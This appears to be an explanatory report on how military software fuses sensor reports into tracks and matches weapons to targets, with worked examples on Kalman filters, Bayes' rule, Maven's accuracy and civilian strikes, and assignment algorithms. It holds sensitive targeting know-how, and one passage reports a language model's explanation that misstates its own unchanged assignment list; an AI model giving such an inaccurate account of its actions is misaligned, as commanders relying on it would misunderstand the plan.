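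## How sensor reports become one operational picture

A shared format lets one country's software read a report from another country's drone. The software must still work out whether that report and a satellite's radar contact concern one truck or two. Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is there, where it is and how certain that is. It produces a track for each object, which is a running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. The operational picture is the shared display of all the tracks, whether friendly, hostile or civilian.

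Software divides the job into five steps, and older statistics still do a large part of it.

| Step | Question | Older statistical methods | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything there? | Thresholds on radar and radio signals | Finds and labels objects in images and video |
| Alignment | Where and when, on one map and one clock? | Geometry, clock correction, prediction of motion | Matches images to maps and older images |
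| Association | Do two reports concern one object? | Distance tests, multiple-hypothesis tracking | Scores possible pairs, compares appearance |
| Track updating | Where is it now, and how fast is it moving? | Kalman filter | Learns how objects tend to move |
| Identification | What is it, and whose? | Bayes' rule, libraries of known signals | Classifies images and signals |

### Detection

Machine learning does nearly all the detection in images and video. Engineers train a computer-vision program on pictures in which people have marked the objects by hand. In a new picture, the program draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a label and a score. A user or engineer sets the score above which the system reports a detection. With a lower threshold, the system finds more launchers but also raises more false alarms.

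The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2023. Its task is harder than most commercial uses of the technology. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency until November 2025, told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view. An object that NGA needs to identify fills about 0.02% of a satellite image, and its owner is often trying to hide it. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is a patch about 14 pixels wide and 14 high.

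Labelled examples are expensive. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* reports a labelling effort worth more than $700 million. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, described a field kit that also lets troops train their own detectors in hours or days, a job that used to take months.

Hills, waves and rain all return radar echoes, so a typical radar program measures the background around each small cell of its view and reports a detection only if the echo in that cell is much stronger. Engineers choose the margin to keep false alarms at a steady rate. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per cell and ten million cells per scan, the radar produces about ten false detections every scan, which later steps have to remove.

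A radio receiver can compare the frequency and rhythm of a signal with a library of known transmitters, and two receivers in different places can locate a transmitter where their bearings cross. Machine learning helps when signals overlap or don't exactly match anything in the library.

Detection also discards information. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) points out that a tracking program that works from detections cannot use anything the detector has left out. If the detection threshold is 0.6 and a launcher under a net scores 0.55 in ten successive frames, the tracker receives nothing, although ten weak scores in the same spot may together be good evidence. An alternative called track-before-detect searches the raw signal for objects that persist over time, but it needs far more computing and has to move more data, which is a problem for a drone on a jammed link.

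### Alignment in time and space

Each sensor reports from its own position and by its own clock. A drone's camera gives a direction and perhaps a distance. To turn these into map coordinates, the software needs the drone's exact position, the angle of the camera and the height of the ground. If the camera's recorded angle is wrong by half a degree, an object 10 kilometres away appears about 87 metres from its true position. A clock error of four seconds misplaces a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour by about 56 metres.

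The software converts all reports to one coordinate system and one clock. It then moves older reports forward along the object's estimated path so that it compares positions at the same moment. Most of this is geometry, but machine learning can help by matching road junctions or buildings in a video frame to a reference image with known coordinates. NGA lists automatically improving the positions of its detections among its objectives.

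Alignment errors are troublesome because more data does not remove them. If a drone's camera angle is always half a degree off, a hundred reports will all be wrong in the same direction. A program that treats the errors as random will average the reports and rate the resulting position as ten times more precise than one from a single report.

### Association

Suppose the truck carrying the anti-ship missile from the first section is driving north on a forest road. An aircraft's radar measures it at 1,000 metres past a bridge, with a standard error of 100 metres. A drone measures it at 1,060 metres, with a standard error of 50 metres. The standard error is the typical size of a measurement's error. If errors follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the true value lies within one standard error of the measurement about two thirds of the time.

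If both sensors saw the same truck, the gap between their reports should have a standard error of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The actual gap is 60 metres, about half that, so the reports are quite consistent with a single truck. A gap of 400 metres would be 3.6 standard errors, and the sensors would probably have seen two trucks.

In a convoy with 50 metres between vehicles, several trucks would pass this test, so the software also compares speed, heading, size and appearance. *Deep LG-Track* (2025), a paper on tracking in video, describes the common method of combining motion and appearance in one table of penalties, with an entry for each possible pairing of a track and a new detection. The program then picks the set of pairings with the lowest total penalty. Learned programs are especially good at comparing appearance, for instance at recognising the same damaged truck from two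 angles.

The number of ways to match new reports to tracks grows fast. Two reports and two tracks can be matched in seven ways, if any report may belong to neither track. Ten reports and ten tracks can be matched in about 235 million ways.

The simplest trackers choose the best set of pairings of reports with tracks and discard the rest. Joint probabilistic data association, a method from the 1980s, instead updates each track using every plausible report, weighted by the probability that the report belongs to that track. Multiple-hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid set out in 1979, keeps several complete explanations of the reports until later evidence shows which is most likely.

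Suppose a launcher and a fuel tanker enter a wood from the west, and two trucks come out on the east side, one on a northern road and one on a southern road. The launcher could be on either road. A tracker that chooses at once may label the tanker "launcher" and keep that label. A multiple-hypothesis tracker might instead keep both possibilities, giving the northern road a probability of 60% and the southern road 40%. If a drone later sees a launch tube on the southern truck, the tracker drops the northern hypothesis. Hypotheses multiply with every ambiguous report, so the program has to keep discarding the unlikely ones, and it sometimes discards the correct one.

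### Updating the track

Once the software has decided that the radar and the drone saw the same truck, it combines their positions. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, where the variance is the standard error squared:

- Radar: 1 ÷ 100² = 0.0001
- Drone: 1 ÷ 50² = 0.0004

The drone's report counts four times as much, so the combined position is (1 × 1,000 + 4 × 1,060) ÷ 5 = 1,048 metres. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(0.0001 + 0.0004), or about 45 metres, which makes it more precise than either report alone. This calculation holds only if the two errors are independent.

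The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, repeats this calculation as an object moves. Each round has three steps. Suppose the truck is moving at 5 metres a second and the drone reports again ten seconds later.

1. Predict. The truck should now be at 1,048 + 50 = 1,098 metres. The driver may have braked or sped up, so the filter adds some uncertainty, here 30 metres. The standard error grows to √(45² + 30²), or about 54 metres.
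2. Compare. The drone reports 1,120 metres, again with a standard error of 50. The difference from the prediction, called the innovation, is 22 metres.
3. Correct. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new report. The fraction, called the Kalman gain, is 54² ÷ (54² + 50²), or about 0.54. The new estimate is 1,098 + 0.54 × 22, or about 1,110 metres, with a standard error of 37.

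A full filter estimates speed and direction in the same way, with matrices in place of single numbers. When no reports arrive, it can only repeat the first step. *Deep LG-Track* notes that errors then accumulate and the predicted position drifts from the true one. If each ten seconds adds an independent 30 metres of uncertainty, the truck's uncertainty grows from 45 metres to 86 after a minute without reports and 170 after five. In practice the error grows faster, because the speed is uncertain too.

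*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, lists the filter's three assumptions: motion and measurement follow linear equations, the errors are bell-shaped with a known spread and an average of zero, and the future depends only on the present state. Trackers often work well even when these assumptions hold only roughly, but the survey finds that learned models of motion do better in the general case. For example, a truck driver who turns into a side road whenever a drone appears does not fit the filter's assumptions, but a program trained on many such drivers may predict the turn.

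### Learned trackers

Some newer trackers replace association and updating with a single trained network. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* cites MOTR, a video tracker that represents each object by a list of learned numbers and revises them with every frame. Others keep the older structure and train only parts of it. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) presents a tracker of this mixed type. A network scores every pairing of a track and a report. A mathematical procedure then adjusts the scores so that, as far as possible, each report goes to one track and each track takes one report. The tracker revises positions using a Kalman update with a small learned correction, and it gives each track a probability that its object exists.

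Liu and Dai tested the tracker in simulations with up to 16 moving point objects. The simulations averaged 5 to 15 false reports per frame, and each object had a 5% to 15% chance of being missed. The error score in the table adds position errors to penalties for missed and false objects, so lower is better.

| Tracker | Type | Average error score | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-hypothesis tracking | Statistical | 1.585 | 89 ms |
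| Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture | Statistical, newer | 1.066 | 81 ms |
| Track-MT3 | Learned | 1.093 | 117 ms |
| Liu and Dai's tracker | Mixed | 0.882 | 31 ms |

The mixed tracker's error is 17% lower than that of the best statistical method. Much of that gain depends on a constraint that engineers built in, because the error rose to 1.524 when Liu and Dai removed the rule that pairs each report with one track. In the most crowded setting, the mixed tracker barely beat Track-MT3.

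Liu and Dai gave the older methods the true noise and false-alarm rates, which made the comparison fairer, but they handicapped multiple-hypothesis tracking by limiting it to eight hypotheses. Their own tracker combines all explanations into one estimate per object, which they name as its main limitation when ambiguity lasts, so it would be at a disadvantage with the two trucks in the wood. The same simulator produced the training and test data, and it did not combine different kinds of sensor. The result is good evidence that learned parts can improve a tracker under conditions like those in its training, but it provides little evidence of how the tracker would perform on a battlefield.

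### Identification

A track can locate a vehicle accurately and still mislabel it. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 900 other vehicles, and a detector flags 90% of the launchers and mistakenly flags 10% of the other vehicles. It flags 90 launchers and 90 other vehicles, so a flagged vehicle has only a 50% chance of being a launcher, even though the detector classifies 90% of all vehicles correctly.

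A second sensor with the same error rates then looks at the 180 flagged vehicles. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags 81 of the 90 launchers and 9 of the 90 other vehicles. Of the 90 vehicles that both sensors have flagged, 81 are launchers, so each has a 90% chance of being one.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Each independent detection multiplies the odds by the true-alarm rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The odds start at 1:9, rise to 1:1 (50%) after the first detection, and reach 9:1 (90%) after the second. If the second message only copies the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 50%.

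How common launchers are in an area matters as much as the sensor's accuracy. If launchers are 1% of the vehicles, one detection raises the probability that a vehicle is a launcher to 8%, and two independent detections raise it to 45%. A detector that works well around a missile base can therefore mislead its users when they point it at an ordinary road, even if its error rates are the same.

Sensor reports are rarely fully independent. Two cameras whose software was trained on the same images will tend to mistake the same tanker for a launcher. Radio intercepts are prone to different errors from camera images, so an intercept usually adds more than a second camera would. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looked for several overlapping sources behind an identification. In 2025, NGA was running at least three tests of models that combine images with text and other kinds of data.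 Whitworth called the results promising but gave no figures.

Engineers developing AI for air combat have little good data on hostile aircraft because countries hide what their aircraft can do. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) describes a test in which AI helped an F-35 identify targets, which pilots usually have to do beyond visual range. Lockheed Martin, the jet's maker, said the software could speed up and improve decisions.

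### Counting one report twice

A network built to share everything makes it easy to mistake a copy of a report for confirmation of it. Suppose a drone crew reports a probable launcher. An intelligence cell mentions it in a summary, and an allied headquarters enters the summary in its own database, which feeds back into the first network. The same observation has arrived three times, under three names. If the software treats the arrivals as independent, it raises the probability of a launcher from 50% to 90% to almost 99%, when it should have stayed at 50%.

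Counting the same data twice also makes a position look more precise than it is. If a program combines the truck's position estimate of 1,048 metres with a copy of that estimate, the position stays the same but the standard error falls from 45 metres to 32, although nobody has taken another measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the same overconfidence in robots and adds less obvious causes, such as two sensors that rely on the same map.

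The most direct way to catch duplicate reports is to record where the data came from. If every report keeps the identifier of the original observation, software can recognise the copies. This fails when someone summarises several reports without including the identifiers, or removes the source to keep it secret. NGA puts the label "machine-generated GEOINT" on intelligence products that AI has made from imagery and maps. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label also shows which steps were automated, such as image analysis or distribution. That helps a commander decide how far to trust the product, but to catch duplicates, software would also need to know which image the product was made from.

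*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that members of a network exchange new information where possible, meaning the innovations and their uncertainty. If each member sends its whole estimate, every message repeats information the others have already received.

Covariance intersection is a remedy for cases in which nobody knows how far two estimates overlap. Ordinary fusion adds the inverse variances of both. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them:

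1 ÷ V = w ÷ V₁ + (1 − w) ÷ V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates, V is the variance of the result, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, usually chosen to minimise V. If both estimates are the same report with a standard error of 45 metres, the result also has a standard error of 45 metres for any w, so counting the same report twice does not make the track look more precise.

Covariance intersection is overly cautious when sensor errors are independent. With the independent radar and drone reports, its best result ignores the radar and keeps the drone's 1,060 metres, with an error of 50 metres. The method does better when sensors have different strengths. If one radar has an error of 10 metres from north to south and 100 from east to west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give about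 10, but only if the errors were independent. *Distributed Estimation for a 3-D Moving Target in Quaternion Space* (2024) notes that covariance intersection's stated error can be much larger than the true one, and favours a variant, inverse covariance intersection, that gives a tighter error estimate.

It is unclear how Maven handles this. CSIS writes that Maven's map "fuses all available sources" and makes it easy to move between kinds of sensor. That could mean the software merges the reports statistically, or that it shows them in layers and leaves an analyst to decide which belong together. With layers, an analyst who sees three symbols in one place can still make the same mistake as a program.

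### What language models add

Analysts usually use language models after the tracks exist, to query the data. An analyst might ask, "Which bridges carried more heavy trucks this week than last?" In a typical design, the model turns the question into a database search, ordinary software does the counting, and the model writes the answer. The analyst can inspect the search if the answer looks odd. According to CSIS, Palantir described two such examples in March 2026. In one, users could query detections from an outside AI system in plain language. In the other, an AI assistant took detections from drone sensors and suggested what to do next.

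Language models could also be used to find patterns over time. A computer-vision program may flag the same three trucks at a warehouse every Tuesday and treat each visit as a new detection. Sean Batir suggested that a language model that can process thousands of detections alongside written reports may identify the routine. A statistical program could also find it if someone thought to look for weekly visits.

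Summaries save the most reading and are the hardest to check. A model may shorten "probable launcher, partly hidden, one source" to "launcher". It may also describe three documents as agreeing when all three come from the same drone crew. A useful summary has to keep expressions of uncertainty and link each statement to its original report.

According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official cited in Manson's book said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Those figures measure only speed, but Whitworth's 2025 speech did include an error figure for a system that processes text, used for maritime safety rather than targeting. The system sorts 1,100 safety messages a day, with 35% fewer data-entry errors than before.

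### Published accuracy figures

Public figures on how well Maven detects objects are few and old. In December 2017, a week after its first program began analysing drone video in the Middle East, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of February 2024, gives a success rate of about 60% for Maven and 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven had been trained mostly on desert images and did worse elsewhere. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that Maven had got worse, because the tests used different images and probably different objects.

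The corps also tested people and software together. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led its work on Maven, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI alone reached 44% precision and people alone about 85%. When the AI showed people where to look, the result was above 95%. This is the best public argument for combining the two, although O'Callaghan was describing his own project.

The 44% precision figure is also easy to misread. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and it can be low because the detector is poor or because the objects are rare. The launcher detector in the example above had a precision of 50%, although it found 90% of the launchers and wrongly flagged only 10% of other vehicles. Judging a detector also requires knowing the share of real objects it finds, which O'Callaghan's figure does not include.

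All these numbers should be treated as historical. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps and its contractors revised the software in 90-day cycles. In one case, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and the developers improved it. The current programs are probably much better, but there seem to be no comparable public figures for them. NGA's web page says that Maven has helped improve the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed human" performance, but it gives no number, test or type of terrain.

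Whitworth said in May 2025 that the best way to measure NGA's year was by how quickly its models ran, and that their delay had fallen by 80%. Defense One (2025) described this delay as the time between an object's appearance and its detection, but in the speech Whitworth meant only the time the models take to process data. Suppose a satellite passes once an hour and processing takes five minutes. An 80% cut saves four minutes, and a truck that arrives just after the satellite has passed still goes unseen for about an hour. NGA had also accredited two models under a new scheme to check their quality, but a faster or accredited model is not necessarily more accurate.

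### What the picture leaves out

After all five steps, the truck appears on a commander's screen as a red symbol. The symbol may look the same whether the probability that the truck is a launcher is 55% or 99%, and whether its position is accurate to 37 metres or 500. Software can show the probability and draw an ellipse around the likely position, but with a thousand tracks on the screen, the ellipses overlap and users have good reason to switch them off.

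The picture can similarly hide how long ago a track was last observed. A Kalman filter keeps moving the symbol after the last report, so a track that nobody has observed for five minutes can travel along the road as smoothly as one under constant watch. A display can fade old tracks or show the time of the last observation. These cues are simple to build, but an operator in a hurry can easily overlook them.

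Things that no sensor was looking for are the hardest to see on such a map. A field that looks empty on the screen may be one that no drone has visited. Maven outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, but only if someone has listed them, so it would not mark a warehouse that a family moved into last week. A list can also be out of date. According to press reports, the US intelligence behind a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, was outdated.

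A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows that a correct detection can still lead to civilian deaths. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance was focused there. Maven detected a vehicle some 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The detection gave no information about who was in the vehicle, and the occupants were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only this year, in Manson's book (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

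## How software matches targets to weapons

Once the operational picture shows several hostile objects, someone has to decide which weapons to use against which targets. Distributing limited weapons over targets to achieve the greatest expected effect is a mathematical problem called weapon-target assignment. An example is assigning twenty weapons that differ in range and accuracy to thirty enemy launchers.

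Operations researchers have studied how to match weapons to targets since the 1950s. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) treated the task as related to the "personnel-assignment" problem, in which a manager fits people to jobs. Weapons are harder to assign because their effects overlap. A second missile fired at a truck adds less than the first, because the first may already have destroyed the truck.

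### The formula and a small example

The usual version asks for the assignments x that make this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ wⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets.
- wⱼ is the value of target j, a score that people choose.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j if it is fired at that target.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon i to target j and 0 if it does not. Each weapon can go to one target at most, so a weapon's x values add up to no more than 1.
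- Πᵢ means "multiply over all weapons", and Σⱼ means "add over all targets".

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that target j survives weapon i. The exponent keeps that factor in the product if weapon i is assigned to target j and turns it into 1 otherwise. The product is the chance that target j survives everything fired at it, and the sum is the value the planner expects to remain. Minimizing the sum maximizes the value the planner expects to destroy.

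Suppose there are two weapons and two targets, with these hit chances:

| | Target 1 (worth 10) | Target 2 (worth 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weapon B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A planner who takes the best single pairing first sends A to target 1, where it destroys an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 7.2 at target 2. B then adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 at target 2, slightly more than the 1.4 it would add as a second shot at target 1, for a total of 9.6. A planner who considers both weapons together sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, because B is much less effective against target 2 than against target 1.

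| Plan | Expected value destroyed | Chance of destroying target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A on 1, B on 2 | 9.6 | 20% |
| A on 2, B on 1 | 14.2 | 90% |
| Both on 1 | 9.4 | 0% |
| Both on 2 | 7.4 | 92% |

The joint plan destroys almost 50% more than the first plan with the same two weapons. This is the main argument for letting software do the matching. People can find the better plan in a table of four numbers, but they can't do so reliably in a table of six hundred.

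### Optimal for the inputs

Suppose target 2 is a bus that a detector has mislabelled as a launcher, and nobody has caught the mistake. The plan that scores 14.2 sends the better weapon at the bus and has a 90% chance of destroying it, compared with 20% under the lower-scoring plan. With the right label, the software would have sent both weapons to target 1. A better algorithm would not help, because this one correctly solved the problem for the data it was given.

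The target values are also inputs, and no sensor measures them. In this example, they matter much less than whether target 2 is a launcher at all. The joint plan stays the best one for any value of target 2 between about 2.7 and 350, so two officers could disagree widely about the launcher's importance and still get the same plan.

Software could account for the doubt. Suppose data from two sensors give a 90% probability of a launcher, and staff assign a negative value to destroying a bus. Once that penalty passes about 45 points, more than four times the value of target 1, the best plan becomes sending both weapons to target 1. Many people would object to writing down such a number, but a program with no entry for it treats it as zero.

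Even with correct labels, the best match of weapons to targets depends on how the planner scores the result. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) contrasts two ways of scoring a missile defence. One assigns a value to each incoming missile and tries to shoot down as much value as possible, while the other assigns values to the places under attack and tries to save as much of that value as possible.

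In a hypothetical attack, ten missiles target each of two equally valuable air bases, and the defender has 20 interceptors. Each interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time, and a missile that gets through destroys its base 90% of the time. Hosein and Athans used these probabilities in one of their illustrations.

- One interceptor per missile stops 16 of the 20 missiles on average. Each base survives with a probability of (1 − 0.9 × 0.2)¹⁰, or 14%, so the defender expects to save 0.27 bases.
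- Two interceptors for each missile aimed at the first base, and none for the rest, stop only 9.6 missiles. The first base survives with a probability of 69%, and the second is almost certainly lost.

The even spread is far better by the count of missiles, but the defender will probably lose both bases. Hosein and Athans call the alternative a preferential defence. For it to work, the defender must know where each missile will land, and someone must decide which base to give up.

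### Exact methods

In 1986 S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved that the problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to solve every large case without the work growing exponentially. If each of 10 weapons can go to any of 10 targets or stay unused, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible plans. With 20 of each, the number of plans has 27 digits.

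Exact methods find the best plan without trying every one. One technique, branch and bound, splits the plans into groups and calculates the best result that any plan in each group could achieve. In the small example, once the program has found the plan worth 14.2, it can discard the whole group of plans that send A to target 1 without checking each one. That pairing gives 8 and B can add at most 1.6, so no plan in the group can exceed 9.6.

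In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003), Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could solve general problems with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their branch-and-bound programs solved cases with 80 of each. For larger cases, they started from a reasonable plan and improved it by moving weapons around a ring of targets. One such exchange would turn the 9.6 plan into the 14.2 plan. This method found almost optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds.

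*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reformulates the problem so that the program chooses among complete bundles of weapons for each target. The program starts with a few bundles and generates new ones only if they could improve the plan. On a laptop, it can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets, and it finds exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

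The proof that the problem is hard concerns the worst cases, and ordinary cases are evidently much easier. A corps headquarters with a few dozen weapons therefore has little reason to settle for a poor plan on the grounds that a better one takes too long to compute. It may have other reasons to do so, because an exact solver needs every weapon's data in one place and has to start again when a target moves out of range. The formula may also omit whatever matters most that day.

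### Greedy rules

A greedy rule makes the best single assignment, then the next best, and never revises an earlier choice. It can miss the best plan, as it did with the 9.6 plan above, but it always finds the best plan when all the weapons are alike.

Suppose three identical missiles each have a 60% chance of destroying either of two targets, worth 10 and 8. The first missile adds an expected 6 at target 1 and 4.8 at target 2, so it goes to target 1. A second shot there would add only 2.4, so the next missile goes to target 2. The third goes to target 1, where it adds 2.4, compared with 1.9 at target 2. This plan gives the highest possible total, 13.2, because each extra shot at a target adds less than the one before and no early choice rules out a better one later.

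The method dates to *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959). Hosein and Athans later extended the proof to any case with this kind of diminishing returns. But when the weapons differ, as in a kill web that joins howitzers, jets and jammers, a greedy rule can use a versatile weapon on a target that a specialised one could have handled.

Missile defence has relied on such shortcuts for decades. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs paper for Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, cited NP-completeness as its reason for using approximate rules, some of them from artificial intelligence. *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Kline, 2017) presented a fast rule that came within 6% of the best plan on small problems in a tiny fraction of the time. For a ship with seconds to respond,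 a fast plan that is 6% worse is probably better than a slow one that is optimal.

### Learned programs

Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a program assigns weapons in a very large number of simulated battles and adjusts itself based on the score for each result. Training is slow, but the trained program can propose a plan quickly. *A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) presents one such program, ARFA, which did better than a selection of exact and approximate algorithms.

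No program can find a better plan than an exact method that has run to the end, so a program can outperform one only by being faster or when a time limit stops the exact method early. Bertsimas and Paskov's method has also made exact solutions much harder to beat on speed. Learned programs seem more promising for problems that do not fit the formula, such as battles in which targets move, hide and shoot back. But these programs learn from a simulated enemy, which may behave differently from a real one.

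Language models need no special training for the task. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, two engineers at the German Aerospace Center, let one direct a simulated air defence with ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three places to protect. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each decision went through the same steps:

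1. Ordinary software calculated the distance and closing speed for every pair, and the time until each target would reach its goal.
2. It wrote these numbers into a prompt, along with threat levels, priorities and the previous assignment.
3. The model answered with a list of ten numbers, one target for each interceptor.
4. Ordinary software checked the list. If the format was wrong, it asked again, and after repeated failures a classical solver took over.

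Each query took one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds, before any reached a protected zone. Classical methods did about equally well.

The test shows that a language model can match weapons to targets in an easy case, but it gives no reason to prefer one. The test used a single scenario on a flat map, and the targets did not manoeuvre. In the published procedure, a classical solver produced the first assignment. The model's instructions were to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a model that only repeated the assignment it was given might have done well.

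Autenrieb and Ostermann argue that their approach is easier to interpret and avoids the need to choose weights for distance, speed and priority. But the weights are still inside the model, where a commander cannot read or change them. The model's explanation may also contradict its plan. In the paper's sample answer, a sentence reports that two interceptors have new targets, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one, so an officer who read only the sentence would misunderstand the plan. The sample is an illustration and may not be a recorded output.

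Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and would probably handle harder scenarios. A standard solver will still be faster and cheaper for the arithmetic, and its answer comes with a proof that no better one exists. A language model is better suited to turning an order such as "protect the port until the ferries have left" into values and limits that a solver can use.

### Bidding when links are poor

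All these methods depend on one computer having the whole table of hit chances. If jamming splits the network, the units may have to work out an assignment among themselves. They also have reason to keep the exchange short, because every radio message can reveal a unit's position.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method based on auctions. Each unit starts with a list of the targets and their values, plus the hit chances and costs of only its own weapons. The method then repeats two phases.

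1. Auction: each unit works out how much each of its weapons would improve the shared plan by moving to each target. It sends out a ranked list of the moves that help.
2. Consensus: every unit merges all the lists, accepts the best move, deletes every move that conflicts with it, accepts the best of those left, and so on. Two moves conflict if they use the same weapon or affect the same target.

All units process the same merged list by the same rules, so they arrive at the same plan without a headquarters. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from moves that do not conflict can be added together, because each target's term in the formula depends only on the weapons sent to that target. Units can therefore accept several moves per round without recalculating, which reduces the number of messages they send. In simulations, the method produced better plans with less communication than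 two older methods. The consensus-based auction algorithm cannot send several weapons to one target, and GRAPE accepts a move from only one unit at a time.

In the small example, the auction misses the best plan. The first-round bids are 8 for A on target 1, 7.2 for A on target 2, 7 for B on target 1 and 1.6 for B on target 2. The units accept the first bid, delete the two that conflict with it and accept the last, for a total of 9.6. In the second round, neither unit can improve the plan by moving its own weapon. Swapping targets would raise the total to 14.2, but the units cannot bid for a swap, so the auction stops at 9.6. Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops at a plan that no single move can improve, which may not be the best plan overall.

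The method also depends on communication more than its purpose suggests. Units relay each other's lists, but each unit must receive every participant's list before it updates the plan. If jamming permanently cuts off one battery's communications, the others need a rule for continuing without it. A time limit would let them continue, but two groups that had received different lists could then send their weapons to the same target.

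### Several rounds

A defender can save interceptors by checking the result of one shot before firing another, if there is time for a second shot. If each interceptor works 70% of the time, firing two at once gives a 91% chance of stopping a missile. Firing the second only if the first misses gives the same chance but uses 1.3 interceptors on average.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied how to divide fire when such rounds repeat. In their model, a commander faces incoming threats, some harder to hit than others, and fires a fixed number of interceptors each round. After each round, the commander learns which threats are left and divides the next batch among them. They considered three aims: clearing all the threats as quickly as possible, stopping every one before a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already destroyed.

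The best policy is hard to compute. With 10 threats and 20 interceptors, there are about 10 million ways to divide the first round alone. But a very simple rule does surprisingly well, which is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible over the surviving threats, regardless of how hard each one is to hit. Chen and colleagues proved several results about this rule.

- It is the best policy for all three aims if the threats are equally hard to hit, or if the defender has at most two interceptors per round.
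- If the number of interceptors grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds on average to clear an attack, however large the attack is.
- If the range of difficulty is limited, so is the loss. For instance, if a single interceptor fails between 30% and 50% of the time, depending on the threat, even fire takes at most twice as long as the best policy.

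Dividing shots evenly works worst when some threats are much harder to stop than others and there is only one chance to fire. Suppose six interceptors face two missiles, and a single shot has a 10% chance of stopping the first and a 90% chance of stopping the second. Firing three at each gives a 27% chance of stopping both. Firing five at the harder missile and one at the easier one raises that to 37%. The gap can become much larger with more threats.

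Adding more rounds changes the best allocation again, and not always in an obvious way. In one of the paper's examples, a defender has three interceptors per round for three rounds against three threats, and a single shot fails against them 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, respectively. The best first round fires two shots at the hardest threat and one at the next hardest, leaving the easy one for later. In another example, the defender has three interceptors per round for two rounds against one hard threat and three moderate ones, and the best first round fires nothing at the hard one.

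Chen and colleagues also designed greedy rules that account for difficulty. One of these rules always achieves at least 63% of the useful shots that the best policy would. The researchers tested the rules on every combination of two to seven threats and one to three interceptors per threat, with a two-round deadline and failure rates between 5% and 95%. These cases are small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and the greedy rules came close to it. Spreading fire evenly across threats also performed well when there were enough interceptors for the number of threats.

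In practice, a defender who does not know the hit chances may lose little by ignoring them. That weakens the case for elaborate AI in this one task, since a one-sentence rule needs no training data or classified table of probabilities. But the model generously assumes that the commander always learns correctly which threats are left, that no new threats arrive, and that interceptors never run low. It also requires the commander to fire every available interceptor in every round, so it cannot show how many to save.

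### What the tools do

Public accounts of American command systems mostly describe software that recommends weapons rather than assigning them. Maven, for instance, produces a ranked list and leaves the choice of weapon to the user. Even a ranking by time, distance and fuel depends on how much weight each factor is given. If a jet can arrive in 12 minutes but has fuel for only one pass, and an armed drone needs 25 minutes but can stay for hours, the jet ranks higher when time counts most and the drone when fuel does.

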